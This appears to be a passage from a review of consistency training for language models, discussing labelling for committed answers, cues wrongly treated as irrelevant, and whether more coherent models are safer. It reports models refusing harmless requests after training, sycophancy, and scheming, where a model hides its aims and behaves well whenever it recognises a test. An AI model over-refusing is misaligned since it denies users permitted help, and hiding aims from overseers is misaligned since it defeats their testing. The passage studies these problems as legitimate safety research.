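Pres and colleagues acknowledged that a model can satisfy a consistency check by saying nothing useful. Africa and Mani suspect this happens when a method selects from many candidates, because generic answers are easier to keep consistent, but they didn't measure it directly. Irpan and colleagues noticed that BCT led Gemini to refuse harmful requests in more uniform language, while ACT produced more varied refusals with more explanation. Uniform language is acceptable in a refusal, but it would make an answer about the ventilator much less useful.

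A labeller could first check whether each answer commits to a position. For example, someone who reads the model's answers about the ventilator and the charity should be able to predict its answer about a kidney. "It depends on the circumstances" doesn't allow that prediction, but "it depends on whether the resource can be divided" does. The labeller should prefer a dialogue that takes a position to one that doesn't, even if the first has a small unresolved tension. Including such pairs would prevent a reward model from scoring a dialogue highly just because its answers don't conflict.

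Researchers have tested the general idea of combining a group reward with the quality of each answer, as Poly-EPO does in mathematics, but the prediction test for dialogues is untested. It could go wrong if labellers began to prefer simple rules because they are easier to predict, so labellers should accept a condition that the model states clearly and applies correctly.

#### Ignoring a real difference between cases

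BCT requires someone to decide which cues are irrelevant. A user's dislike of lotteries shouldn't change what the model says is fair, but learning that two patients can share the ventilator should. If a developer treats both as irrelevant, the training will teach the model to ignore a fact that settles the question.

Models can also overgeneralise from well-chosen cues. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much information. The refusals of harmless requests may be an example, since the model stopped distinguishing some harmless requests from similar-looking harmful ones. Gautam and colleagues found a comparable problem with one of their new methods. It stopped a model from adopting a harmful historical figure's personality after reading facts about that person's life, but it also made the model behave worse with harmless personalities.

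The remedy is to train on cases that should get different answers as well as cases that should get the same one. A dataset could pair the ventilator with a kidney, which also can't be divided, and with a supply of medicine, which can. The preferred dialogue would treat the ventilator and the kidney alike and the medicine differently. If both kinds of pair are equally common, a model can't do well by always giving the same answer or by always finding a distinction.

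The experiments on edited photographs tested this approach on cases where each version had a known answer. No one appears to have tested it on moral distinctions, where labellers may disagree about which differences matter. For refusals, Irpan and colleagues note that developers normally add examples of harmless requests that look harmful. They expected these examples to reduce the problem but left them out to compare the methods on their own.

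### Are more coherent models safer?

These failures concern particular answers, but the 2026 discussion of *LLM coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* raises the larger question of whether developers should want more coherent AI systems at all.

The post proposes generating many versions of a prompt, such as "Alice and Bob are talking" and "Bob and Alice are talking", and training a model to respond to all of them in nearly the same way. It argues that this would make the model's character more predictable, help it generalise, and make it vary less from one conversation to another. It also argues that if an advanced AI might one day reflect on its conflicting values and unify them in a dangerous way, it would be safer for this to happen gradually, while people could still notice the signs and respond.

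One commenter replied that future AIs are dangerous largely because they will be coherent. On this view, the research would let people study realistic examples of dangerous systems earlier, but would also create those systems earlier. The commenter therefore favoured using the method on research models but not on models a company intends to release. Another commenter wondered whether the training would change more than surface answers, and suggested testing whether it made a model more resistant to jailbreaks it had not trained on.

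Gautam and colleagues found that BCT on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy, so the effect can extend beyond the behaviour in the training data. Africa and Mani found some support for both sides. Consistency training often reduced scattered misbehaviour, as one would expect from the post, but it tended to strengthen the fault that was already coherent. They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it, but they expect it to be a coherent fault too.

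Much of the disagreement is about whether training makes a model's behaviour consistent or only its aims. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of conversations, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a hundred test conversations will all miss it. If training made the fault appear in every conversation or in none, it would be easy to tell whether the model had it. But a model could consistently pursue a hidden aim while varying its behaviour, by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Checking its answers to ordinary questions would not reveal this.

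The experiments described here can't settle the dispute because they measured behaviour and internal activations, not aims. Following the commenter's advice to keep consistency training out of released models would also mean giving up a strong defence against jailbreaks to avoid a danger that nobody has yet measured.
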